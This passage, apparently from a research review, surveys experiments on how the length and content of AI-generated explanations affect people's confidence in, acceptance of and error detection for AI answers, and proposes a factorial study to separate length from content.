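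The researchers place the threshold at about 100 characters, which they equate to roughly 50 English words. By the same conversion, their explanations ranged from about 25 to 500 words. The threshold is approximate because the differences they report are between explanations of 50 characters and those of 300 or more. The experiment can show whether people took the advice, but not whether they were right to, because choosing a route is partly a matter of taste.

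A threshold near 50 words would explain why the two larger experiments disagree:

| | Words compared | What readers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 9, then 24–34, then 64–115 | Gave the probability that an answer was correct | Rose at each step |
| Maehigashi and Yamada | About 25, 50, 150 and 500 | Accepted or rejected advice on a route | Higher at 150 and 500 than at 25, with no differences from 50 upwards |
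| Chen and colleagues | None, then about 60, then about 180 | Made a final hiring decision after seeing the AI's | Rose with 60 words, with no clear rise after that |
| Friedman and colleagues | 42 to 150, in thirds | Judged whether an output was correct | Caught most errors in the middle third |

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the short explanations were under 50 words and the long ones were over 50, so confidence should have been higher with the long ones, and it was. In the hiring task, both versions of the reasoning were over 50 words, so the longer one should have added little confidence.

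Another possibility is that confidence keeps rising with length but each additional word adds less, so that readers gain the same amount of confidence each time the text triples in length. That would also fit the results of Steyvers and colleagues, whose explanations went from 9 words to an average of about 27 and then to about 91. But Chen and colleagues also tripled the length of their reasoning, and Maehigashi and Yamada increased theirs from 100 characters to 300 and then to 1,000, and neither team found a further rise. A threshold beyond which extra length has no effect therefore fits somewhat better, assuming that any differences these two teams missed were small.

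Two studies from 2026 found no effect of length, but neither varied it independently. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people chose between a more and a less sustainable option, each with its own explanation. The researchers checked whether people favoured the sustainable option more when its explanation was longer than the other. The odds ratio was 1.24, where 1 would mean no relationship, and the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 1.84, which includes both no effect and a fairly substantial one. The explanations were short and similar in length, averaging 29 words in one condition and 34 in another, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when an explanation triples in length.

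*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) compared chatbot answers that did or did not use personal context and a warm tone. Adding the context made the answers 21 words longer. Length did not predict how much people's confidence changed (p = 0.38), but personalised answers were almost always longer, so the analysis could hardly separate the effects of length and personalisation. When the researchers added length to their statistical model, the effect of personalisation alone was no longer significant either. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* warns against controlling for length in this way, because doing so removes part of the treatment when the treatment works partly by adding text.

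Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, varied how people saw the reasoning instead of how much there was. The 68 participants checked factual claims and saw the reasoning either at once, after a delay, or only if they pressed a button. They accepted the answer 89%, 95% and 88% of the time, respectively, and the differences were not significant. With about 23 people in each group and acceptance so high, the study could have detected only a large effect. A single sentence at the end of the reasoning did affect acceptance, which was 96% when the sentence expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt. If ten words about certainty can change acceptance that much, word count is a poor measure of how persuasive an explanation is.

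### Other reasons for the disagreement

A person's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right can change without affecting whether they accept it. Suppose someone accepts any answer they think is at least 60% likely to be right. If a longer explanation raises their estimate from 70% to 80%, Steyvers and colleagues would record an increase, but Chen and colleagues would record no change because the person would have accepted the answer anyway. If the estimate rises from 55% to 65%, both would record a change. Confidence could therefore keep rising with length after decisions stop changing, which would produce the same disagreement between the studies without any threshold at 50 words.

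The route experiment offers some evidence against this explanation. Maehigashi and Yamada found that length changed how often people accepted the advice but not how much they said they trusted the AI. If ratings were the more sensitive measure, one would expect the opposite. However, rating trust in a system is different from rating the probability that one answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues collected both probabilities and choices on the multiple-choice questions, which would be ideal for this comparison, but their figure of 82% agreement combines explanations of all kinds.

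Participants' knowledge also differed between the experiments. In Wood and colleagues' persuasion experiment, length seemed to sway people mainly when they knew little about a topic. Most of the people judging answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 knew little about the subjects, whereas the hiring managers had studied the past decisions and already made up their minds. They could check the AI's first reason against those decisions, and after that the second and third may not have mattered. If this is why the additional paragraphs had no clear effect, they should have had even less effect when participants had the personality score. The gap between brief and extensive reasoning did shrink, from 0.7 points to 0.4, but a change that small could easily be due to chance.

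Error detection is harder to compare with the other outcomes because it depends on how well people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, as well as how readily they accept outputs in general. Friedman and colleagues found that people caught more errors in medium text than in short text, and accepted correct outputs at about the same rate in medium and long text. If longer text only made people readier to accept outputs, they would have caught fewer errors and accepted more correct outputs as length increased. So even if the advantage of medium length is real, it doesn't show that confidence peaks at medium length and then falls.

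The experiments best support the view that confidence and acceptance level off as explanations get longer. People are readier to believe an AI when it gives a few dozen words of explanation than when it gives no reasons, but the experiments that went well beyond that length found little or no further effect. I would not put much weight on the 50-word figure, because it comes from one task in one language and the other experiments are merely consistent with it. The evidence that even longer explanations reduce confidence or acceptance is weaker still. Very long AI explanations might eventually make people suspect bias, as Catapano found with human writers, but none of these experiments found that they put people off.

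These experiments may not have used long enough explanations to show whether length matters. The longest were in Japanese and ran to 1,000 characters, or about 500 words, while a model's full reasoning trace can be many times longer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that people judged 64.5% of answers correct after seeing a full trace, 58.5% after seeing a summary of it and 57.3% after seeing only the answer. Each group had 25 people judging eight answers each, so a six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

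## Experiments that add or remove the explanation

Some experimenters compare an explained answer with the same answer alone to measure the effect of having any supporting text. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, this effect was much larger than the difference between brief and extensive reasoning. This kind of comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because an explanation adds reasons and facts as well as words.

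An experiment can isolate the effect of an explanation only if both groups see the AI's answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw a paragraph from ChatGPT giving its verdict and reasons. When the verdict was right, people who saw the paragraph judged correctly 87% of the time, against 61% for people with no help. When the verdict was wrong, they judged correctly 35% of the time, against 49%. ChatGPT therefore misled people when it was wrong, but the verdict alone might have had the same effect.

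In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in an experiment on AI systems that only classified text or picked an answer. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or, for an LSAT question, up to two sentences written by a person.

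The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. With beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This happened even though participants learned after every item whether they had been correct. With book reviews, the explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes without help.

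### Sixteen people using ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues first studied chatbot explanations by watching 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person thought aloud while working on a general factual question, a health or legal question and a maths problem. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and they ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. On a scale from 1 to 7, their confidence in the final answer averaged 5.97 when they agreed with a right answer and 6.15 when they agreed with a wrong one.

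Participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for the rise was that they had received more information. These figures are only suggestive because there were so few participants, and a second look at a question might raise confidence by itself.

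Nine of the 16 participants thought that ChatGPT's responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea. Someone who believes it may take a detailed explanation as a sign that the system worked the problem out.

Participants caught ChatGPT's errors mainly by checking sources or noticing contradictions. Across both rounds, they reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. One participant accepted a wrong answer about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, then checked the sources and realised that ChatGPT had used the wrong board size.

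### Right and wrong answers from "Theta"

The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 308 adults in the United States. They preregistered it by recording their analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population. For each question, they saw one response from an AI system called Theta, which was right four times and wrong four times. In each set of four, one response included an explanation, one included three clickable sources, one included both, and one included neither. Participants didn't know how often Theta was right, and they got no feedback.

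Theta was fictional. The researchers produced its explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and limiting the response to one paragraph of 180 words. They made the unexplained versions by deleting everything after the answer. The answer's wording therefore stayed the same, which makes this a cleaner comparison than one between texts from separate prompts.

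The results for agreement, with the gaps calculated from them, were:

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gap (right minus wrong) | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | +5.2 points | +3.0 points |

In the first two columns, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer correctly, and the wrong answers to these tended to sound more plausible. The changes between columns are therefore more informative than whether a gap is above or below zero.

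Without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. With sources, it raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7. Averaged across the two conditions, explanations added about 9 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones. Explanations made people rely more on wrong answers but did not clearly change how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

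The signal detection measures show the same pattern. Adding an explanation lowered the response criterion c by about 0.25 with or without sources, so people accepted answers more readily. The discrimination measure d′ rose from −0.33 to −0.17 without sources and fell from 0.15 to 0.10 with them. This looks like Ann's acceptance shift in the invented example.

Kim and colleagues report no significant interaction between explanations and Theta's correctness in their effect on agreement, so their results don't show that explanations changed how well participants told right answers from wrong ones. They do report such an interaction for sources (p = 0.002). The effect of explanations on participants' accuracy did depend on whether Theta was right (p < 0.001), but a general increase in agreement could produce that result. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who agreed with a wrong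 one was wrong. Anything that made participants agree more across the board would therefore raise their accuracy when Theta was right and lower it when Theta was wrong.

Combining the conditions with and without sources also strengthens the evidence for overreliance. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives p ≈ 0.15 for the 4.6-point rise alone and p ≈ 0.006 for the average rise in agreement with wrong answers.

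Whether the extra reliance does harm depends on how often the AI is right. The next table shows how many decisions people would get right with a more accurate AI, if they accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

| Share of decisions that are correct | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
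| AI right 95% of the time | 64.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 77.1% |

People do best with sources and no explanation when using the weaker AI, and with both when using the stronger one. With the stronger AI, they also do better with only an explanation than with only sources. On these figures, adding an explanation to sources improves accuracy if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

### Confidence and follow-up questions

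Participants rated their confidence in their own final answer, which is slightly different from the reader confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured. Without sources, explanations raised participants' confidence in their own answer from 4.55 to 5.26 out of 7 when Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.47 when Theta was wrong. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Responses with explanations but no sources scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so participants apparently found the wrong answers just as well justified.

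Explanations also made participants less likely to ask a follow-up question. They could write one for Theta, though they would not see a reply. In answers without sources, explanations cut the share who wrote one from 71.4% to 28.2% when Theta was right, and from 65.3% to 27.6% when it was wrong. In a real conversation, people who ask fewer questions might be less likely to discover an error.

Much of this drop may be harmless, though. People who already have an explanation don't need to ask for one. The researchers sorted 200 of the follow-up questions and found that 61% asked about related content, 28.5% asked for sources or explanations, and only 14.5% expressed doubt or disagreement.

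### Sources and contradictions

When answers had no explanation, adding sources raised participants' agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered their agreement with wrong ones by 10. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they clicked, 24.2% if they had links but didn't click, and 19.5% if they had no links. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the advantage of those who clicked may be due to their being more careful.

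A link can also help someone who never opens it. One of Theta's wrong answers was that the eye does not have more than a million moving parts, but the address of a link below it included the words "over 2 million working parts". The links in this experiment were all real and mostly led to accurate pages. Fake or irrelevant links might make a wrong answer look better supported without giving readers any way to correct it.

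Sources made people less likely to agree with wrong answers, but adding an explanation removed most of that effect. Agreement with wrong answers was 68.2% with sources alone, 76.9% with sources and an explanation, and 78.2% with neither. People may have felt less need to check when they saw an explanation, but the evidence for this is weak, as explanations reduced clicking on sources only slightly (p = 0.086).

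Contradictions seemed to make people more cautious. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, 3 contained contradictions. In one, the answer was that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, but the explanation gave figures of 213 million people out of about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). They agreed with 73.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation.

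ChatGPT happened to contradict itself on three questions, about Brazil, the water content of lungs and skin, and egg-laying mammals, so the researchers did not randomise the contradictions. People might have been readier to doubt wrong answers to those questions anyway. Their rate of agreement with the bare wrong answers to the same three questions would help check this, but the 73.2% covers all 12. Even if the contradictions did cause the difference, people still accepted about 7 in 10 of the answers that came with them. Friedman and colleagues, who created contradictions deliberately, also found that people missed many of them.

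### One response at a time, or several together

In their comments, 28 of Kim and colleagues' participants said they went against Theta when it gave no explanation. Every participant saw answers both with and without explanations, so the unexplained ones may have seemed suspicious by comparison. Some of the measured effect could therefore be a penalty for missing explanations, which might be smaller for people who only saw unexplained answers.

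An earlier experiment suggests that comparing responses side by side can greatly affect how people judge them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters getting help with headlines. Participants first saw responses one at a time and rated, among other things, how far they agreed with the statement "I trust this assistant". Average agreement was close to 4 out of 5, with no significant difference between types of response (p = 0.60). When participants then ranked some of the responses side by side, they placed those with explanations clearly above the one without. They also ranked deliberately false explanations below honest ones, a difference that had not appeared in the separate ratings.

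Rankings exaggerate small differences, because people must rank one response above another even if they trust both almost equally. The unexplained response in the ranking was also more than a bare answer, because it began by claiming that the assistant had thought deeply and considered a wide range of possibilities. Some participants said this kind of claim made them trust a response less. They might have ranked a plain headline higher, but the researchers included that only in the separate ratings.

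Kim and colleagues found clear effects without side-by-side comparisons, perhaps because their participants had to decide what was true. An explanation adds little to a headline, which readers can judge by reading it, but is much more useful to someone who doesn't know whether cockroaches or moon jellyfish went to space first. If explanations do matter more in comparisons, they may influence the judges in preference training, who compare responses, more than they influence ordinary users, who usually see only one.

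### When explanations help people find the right answer

An experimenter can also show the answer first and add the explanation afterwards. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* with 27 students, who chose the missing panel in visual puzzles. The students were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation, which was either text or a heat map. Their average confidence at these three stages was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81 on a five-point scale. The answer improved accuracy, while the explanation raised only confidence, although a third look at the puzzle might also have raised confidence.

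*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different task, in which 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer related questions. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with LSAT questions. They gave 80 students ChatGPT-5's answers to ten questions, chosen so that six of the answers were right. One group of 20 saw only the answers. The other three groups also saw either ChatGPT's explanations, the human-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, or the model's probabilities.

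| | Answer only | Human-written explanation | ChatGPT explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right | 62.5% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 36.2% | 47.5% |

With ChatGPT's explanations, students followed more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. Like Ben, they got better at telling the two apart. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text and perhaps notice where it goes wrong. Theta's readers could check most of its facts only by opening a source.

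That can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found that explanations made people perform worse when the AI was wrong. Their explanations were at most two sentences long, and their participants were online workers, whereas Cohen and colleagues recruited students in science and technical subjects. The newer study also had small groups. Its 20-point improvement on wrong answers means 38 corrections out of 80 instead of 22. The paper gives identical test statistics for this measure and for overall accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error.

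Explanations also improved accuracy in the user study reported in *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The 20 volunteers used a diagram of who trusted whom in an online community to work out how much one member trusted another. They answered each of 12 questions with and without an explanation from a language model. With explanations, their accuracy was 29% higher and their confidence 25% higher.

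The task may account for part of this gain. The volunteers were new to it, so an explanation could teach them a method, such as tracing a chain of trust through people the two members had in common. They could then check the steps against the diagram. The researchers also hid the model's final answer to encourage careful reading, so the volunteers had to draw a conclusion from the reasoning.

Still, reasoning often makes the answer obvious even when the last line is missing. The volunteers without explanations had no help from the model, so the gain could come from learning its answer, understanding its reasons, or both. The researchers also don't separate questions the model got right from those it got wrong, so the volunteers may have become more accurate overall while still following its mistakes. Measuring what the reasoning contributed would have required a version that showed only the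 model's answer, like the one Palod and colleagues used as a baseline for one-sided and two-sided explanations.

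## Separating length from what the extra words say

Comparing a long explanation with a short one has the same problem as comparing an explained answer with a bare one. The extra words usually bring extra content, because a model asked to write more finds more to say. The table shows what normally changes along with the word count, using the median lengths of GPT-3.5's explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues:

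| | From 9 words to 34 | From 34 words to 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The first one or two | More, often weaker than the first |
| Claims a reader could check | A few | Several more, with more chances of a visible mistake |
| Definitions, examples and background | Little | Much more |
| Repetition | Little | Often a restatement of the answer |
| Reading time at 240 words a minute | From 2 seconds to 9 | From 9 seconds to 29 |

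In the cart question, both sound points would fit into 34 words, and anything more would add length but nothing relevant to the answer. So if confidence levels off after a few dozen words, as acceptance seemed to in the hiring and route experiments, that may be because readers already have most of the useful content.

More text can also lower confidence. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could notice the contradiction about Brazil's population only because the explanation gave figures. Checkable material may also attract different readers from those who rely on explanations. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI help, reports that trust in the AI was slightly higher among people who used its explanations more, and lower among people who used the underlying evidence more (r = −0.29). People may have turned to the evidence because they distrusted the AI. One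 participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

### Padding, swapping and rewriting

The most direct way to isolate length is to pad a text, as Wood and colleagues did by hand with arguments about environmental preservation. Padding can repeat a point or add true but irrelevant background, and readers may react differently to each. Even pure repetition isn't quite neutral, because a reader who notices it learns something about the writer.

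The reverse method is to keep the word count the same and change the content, for example by replacing a sound reason with an irrelevant fact of the same length. Word count then can't explain any change in confidence. This measures the effect of content at one length, but not the effect of length.

Writing such versions by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite a text and change only one feature. Models tend to change other things too, such as typos and layout. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE*, using film reviews scored by a reward model. In reviews that began with a vowel, they added typos to 30% of the words. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6,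 which suggests that the typos, not the vowel, had lowered the original score.

Their solution is to rewrite twice and compare the two rewrites, leaving the original out. For a short text y, the effect of length is

$$R\bigl(\text{longer}(y)\bigr) - R\bigl(\text{shorter}(\text{longer}(y))\bigr)$$

where R is the score, and the researchers average this difference over many texts. Both versions have been through the model, so both have clean spelling and tidy layout.

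Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature under study. Typo corrections meet the first condition because GPT-4o fixes typos in both directions. When the feature is length, changes in content probably don't meet it, because a model that lengthens a text is likely to add claims and one that shortens it is likely to drop some. The longer version may therefore still contain more information. Double rewriting removes side effects that both rewrites share, but it doesn't separate length from content.

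The side effects matter in practice. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, they found that length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short responses indicated. They suggest that reward models' apparent length bias may come mainly from such comparisons.

### Choosing between a long and a short version

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to compare the choices of reward models with those of people. They made 100 pairs of responses for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. For length, GPT-4o answered one-sentence questions that real users had asked a chatbot. It lengthened each answer, then shortened the longer version, with instructions each time to change nothing else. Three people compared the two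 rewritten versions, chose one or called a tie, and explained their decision in writing. The researchers used the majority decision.

Eleven of the 100 length pairs ended in a tie or a three-way split. People preferred the longer version in 30 of the other 89 (33.7%), while four reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time on average. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. People clearly leaned towards the shorter version, but the reward models' lean towards the longer one is close to what chance could produce. A modest lean like this is compatible with the small effects Reber and colleagues found. The evidence is stronger for the difference between people and reward models.

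The judges often disagreed. Their reported agreement rate of 71.9%, the lowest for any of the five features, implies that all three chose the same version in only 14 of the 89 pairs. If they had chosen at random, all three would have agreed in about 22. The judges preferred shorter text in the set as a whole, but the preference was weak or inconsistent for any particular pair.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report correlations between the features and preferences, averaging −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. These averages cover all five features, so neither is the correlation for length alone.

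The researchers then tried to reduce the reward models' preference for length. They made 1,000 new training examples by lengthening responses that had lost a comparison and keeping them as the losers. After this training, the models preferred the longer version in about 45% of pairs, 15 points less than before. Their disagreement with people about individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so there is no clear evidence that the models became better at picking the responses people picked.

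Judging by the example in the paper, the longer responses in these pairs also differed in content and wording. The base response states in ten words that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version has 41 words and adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol. It also refers to stronger muscles as "muscular fortification". In the pairs that tested jargon, people chose the more technical version only 20.9% of the time, so some of their apparent dislike of length could be a dislike of stilted wording.

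These judges said which response they preferred, not how likely it was to be right. Both versions normally gave the same answer, so a judge who believed them equally had a reason to choose the one that was quicker to read. The same judge might still have been more confident in the answer after seeing only the longer version than after seeing only the shorter one. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people judged one answer at a time and their confidence rose with length. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't separate right responses from wrong ones, so their data can't show whether length helps people notice errors.

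### Explanations with nothing in them

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether empty reasons work for software as they did in the copying machine study. Thirty people, all with a background in computing, used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

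Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. Median trust ratings were also mostly higher with either kind of explanation. With ten people per group, a gap between zero and four could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.09), and Eiband and colleagues present their results only as a description of their sample.

One of the empty explanations promised users the best result if they chose the recommended meal, and the only reason it gave was that the algorithm had calculated it. The promise had content even though the reason didn't, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. If the group without explanations never saw that promise, the comparison tested the promise as well as the empty reason.

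Later studies with empty or weak explanations mostly failed to find the same effect. In Ooge, Kato and Verbert's *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, 37 teenagers used Wiski, a website that recommended maths exercises. One group saw only that an exercise was "recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated", and their trust didn't differ significantly from that of a group with no explanation. A third group saw a real explanation and scored higher than both on a broad measure of trust, but not on a one-question measure. With only 12 or 13 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the empty explanation.

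Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when they saw explanations that made little sense to humans. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible explanations unrelated to its real workings than when it gave none.

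The largest of these experiments is by Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*. They asked 300 people to rate ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), before and after an AI called each claim true or false. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw an implausible explanation, which was vague, off the subject or in favour of the opposite verdict. A third saw a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT. Averaged over the ten claims, the results were:

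| | Verdict only | Implausible explanation | Plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the AI's verdict | 57.5% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| Switched sides, or took a side after having none | 24.3% | 24.9% | 35.2% |

Adding an implausible explanation to the verdict made almost no difference, while adding a plausible one moved about 11 percentage points more people. This suggests that the extra words must look like support for the verdict to sway readers. They don't have to be true. On three of the five claims that the AI got wrong, most people were right beforehand. On all three, the majority stayed right after seeing only the verdict but became wrong after seeing a plausible explanation.

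None of these experiments isolated length. Eiband and colleagues' real explanations were often longer than their empty ones, with 28 words against 11 in one case. Ooge and colleagues compared one line of text with two sentences and a chart, and Sergeeva and colleagues don't describe matching the lengths of their explanations. An implausible explanation, such as one about cats when the claim is about humans, also gives readers a reason to doubt the AI, and that doubt could cancel any benefit of the added length. Neutral filler would have to be dull but sensible, and the same length as the real explanation.

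### Changing the content at a fixed length

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came close to changing content without changing length. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest in one of three ways. They deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on, reversed the meaning of a sentence so that it contradicted another, or added a detail that was not in the picture or description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

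| | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact reasoning | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Reversing a sentence reduced agreement by about 0.7 points, even though it should barely change the word count. Deleting a crucial sentence reduced agreement by only 0.2 points, and many readers didn't notice the missing step. Invented details, which people could check against the picture, lowered trust the most, even though some of them made the text longer. However, the researchers don't report the lengths of the damaged versions, and one sentence is a small change in length.

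The researchers did check length when they varied the tone. Hedged, neutral and confident versions of the same reasoning differed by an average of only 1.5 tokens, the words or word pieces that a model processes. People reported an error 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Confident wording therefore made people less likely to report an error, even though the length barely changed.

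It's less clear that confident wording made people worse at spotting errors. The three rates average 46%, which is too low for flawed reasoning alone, so they appear to include the intact reasoning too. Some of the drop could then be a fall in false alarms, and people may just have become less ready to report an error. However, Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for missing steps.

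Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust, but in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, certainty wording strongly affected confidence. The difference may be due to how much readers could judge for themselves. When the reasoning was intact, average agreement was 5.86 if the verdict matched the one in the benchmark the situations came from, and 2.54 if it didn't. People evidently had their own moral views about the situations, and needed less help from the text than someone facing an unfamiliar physics question.

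*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examined a different kind of content, references to the question itself. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

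Readers can check a cited clue at once. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent explained the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and explained it clearly. The players had already answered nitrogen and kept that answer.

Gor and colleagues didn't control length or assign explanations at random. They measured 57 features of each explanation, including its word count, and tested them one at a time. An explanation that quotes the question may also be longer or come from a better agent, so separate tests can't isolate the effect of quoting. The researchers say that their design cannot establish causes. The features that best predicted players' choices mostly differed from those that best predicted correct answers. The presence of quotation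 marks predicted which explanation players chose with 70% accuracy, but only weakly predicted whether the answer was right. A rating of how well the explanation showed understanding of the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy, but had little relation to what players chose. Citing evidence was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both.

### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment would vary length and content separately and test every combination. It could use 240 factual questions that most people can't answer unaided, with answers from one current model, half of them right and half wrong. The wrong answers should be the model's own mistakes, so that the explanations support them as they would in ordinary use. Each answer would come in six versions:

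| | Words | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | About 10 | 0 |
| Empty explanation | 40 | 0 |
| One reason | 40 | 1 |
| One reason, padded | 120 | 1 |
| Three reasons, compressed | 40 | 3 |
| Three reasons | 120 | 3 |

The last four versions vary length and content independently. The two lengths fall on either side of 50 words, where the effect of length may level off. Half of the padding would be repetition and half true but irrelevant background. When the answer is wrong, at least one reason would have to be false or fail to support the answer, so that a careful reader could notice a flaw.

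To keep other features constant, a model would rewrite every version twice, and all versions would use the same certainty wording and plain layout. Specialists would check that the padded versions add no reasons and the compressed versions omit none, because rewriting twice doesn't guarantee this. Participants would wait 30 seconds before responding to any version, so that longer explanations don't give them more time with the question.

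Each participant would judge 48 answers, eight in each version, and never see the same question twice. They would estimate the probability that each answer is correct, then accept or reject it, and would be paid for accuracy. These responses would give the average confidence, the AUC, and the signal detection measures d′ and c for each version. A separate group would see pairs of versions side by side and say which they prefer.

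The number of participants a study needs depends on how much ratings vary. If one person's ratings typically vary by 25 points, and the effect of length varies by 5 points from person to person, the study would need about 120 people for a 90% chance of detecting an average length effect of 3 points. It would need about 400 to detect a 3-point difference in that effect between right and wrong answers.

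The possible causes predict different results:

| What raises confidence | Padding one reason from 40 words to 120 | Giving three reasons instead of one in 40 words | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length itself | Confidence rises for right and wrong answers alike | No change | No change |
| The number of reasons | No change | Confidence rises for right and wrong answers alike | No change |
| The quality of the reasons | No change, or a fall | Confidence rises mainly for right answers | Higher with three reasons |
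| Having any explanation at all | No change | No change | No change |

If confidence depends only on whether there is an explanation, people should be more confident with an empty explanation than with a bare answer, and no more confident with a real explanation than with an empty one. Several causes may also act together. For instance, padding might raise confidence when there is only one reason, but lower it when it makes three good reasons hard to find.

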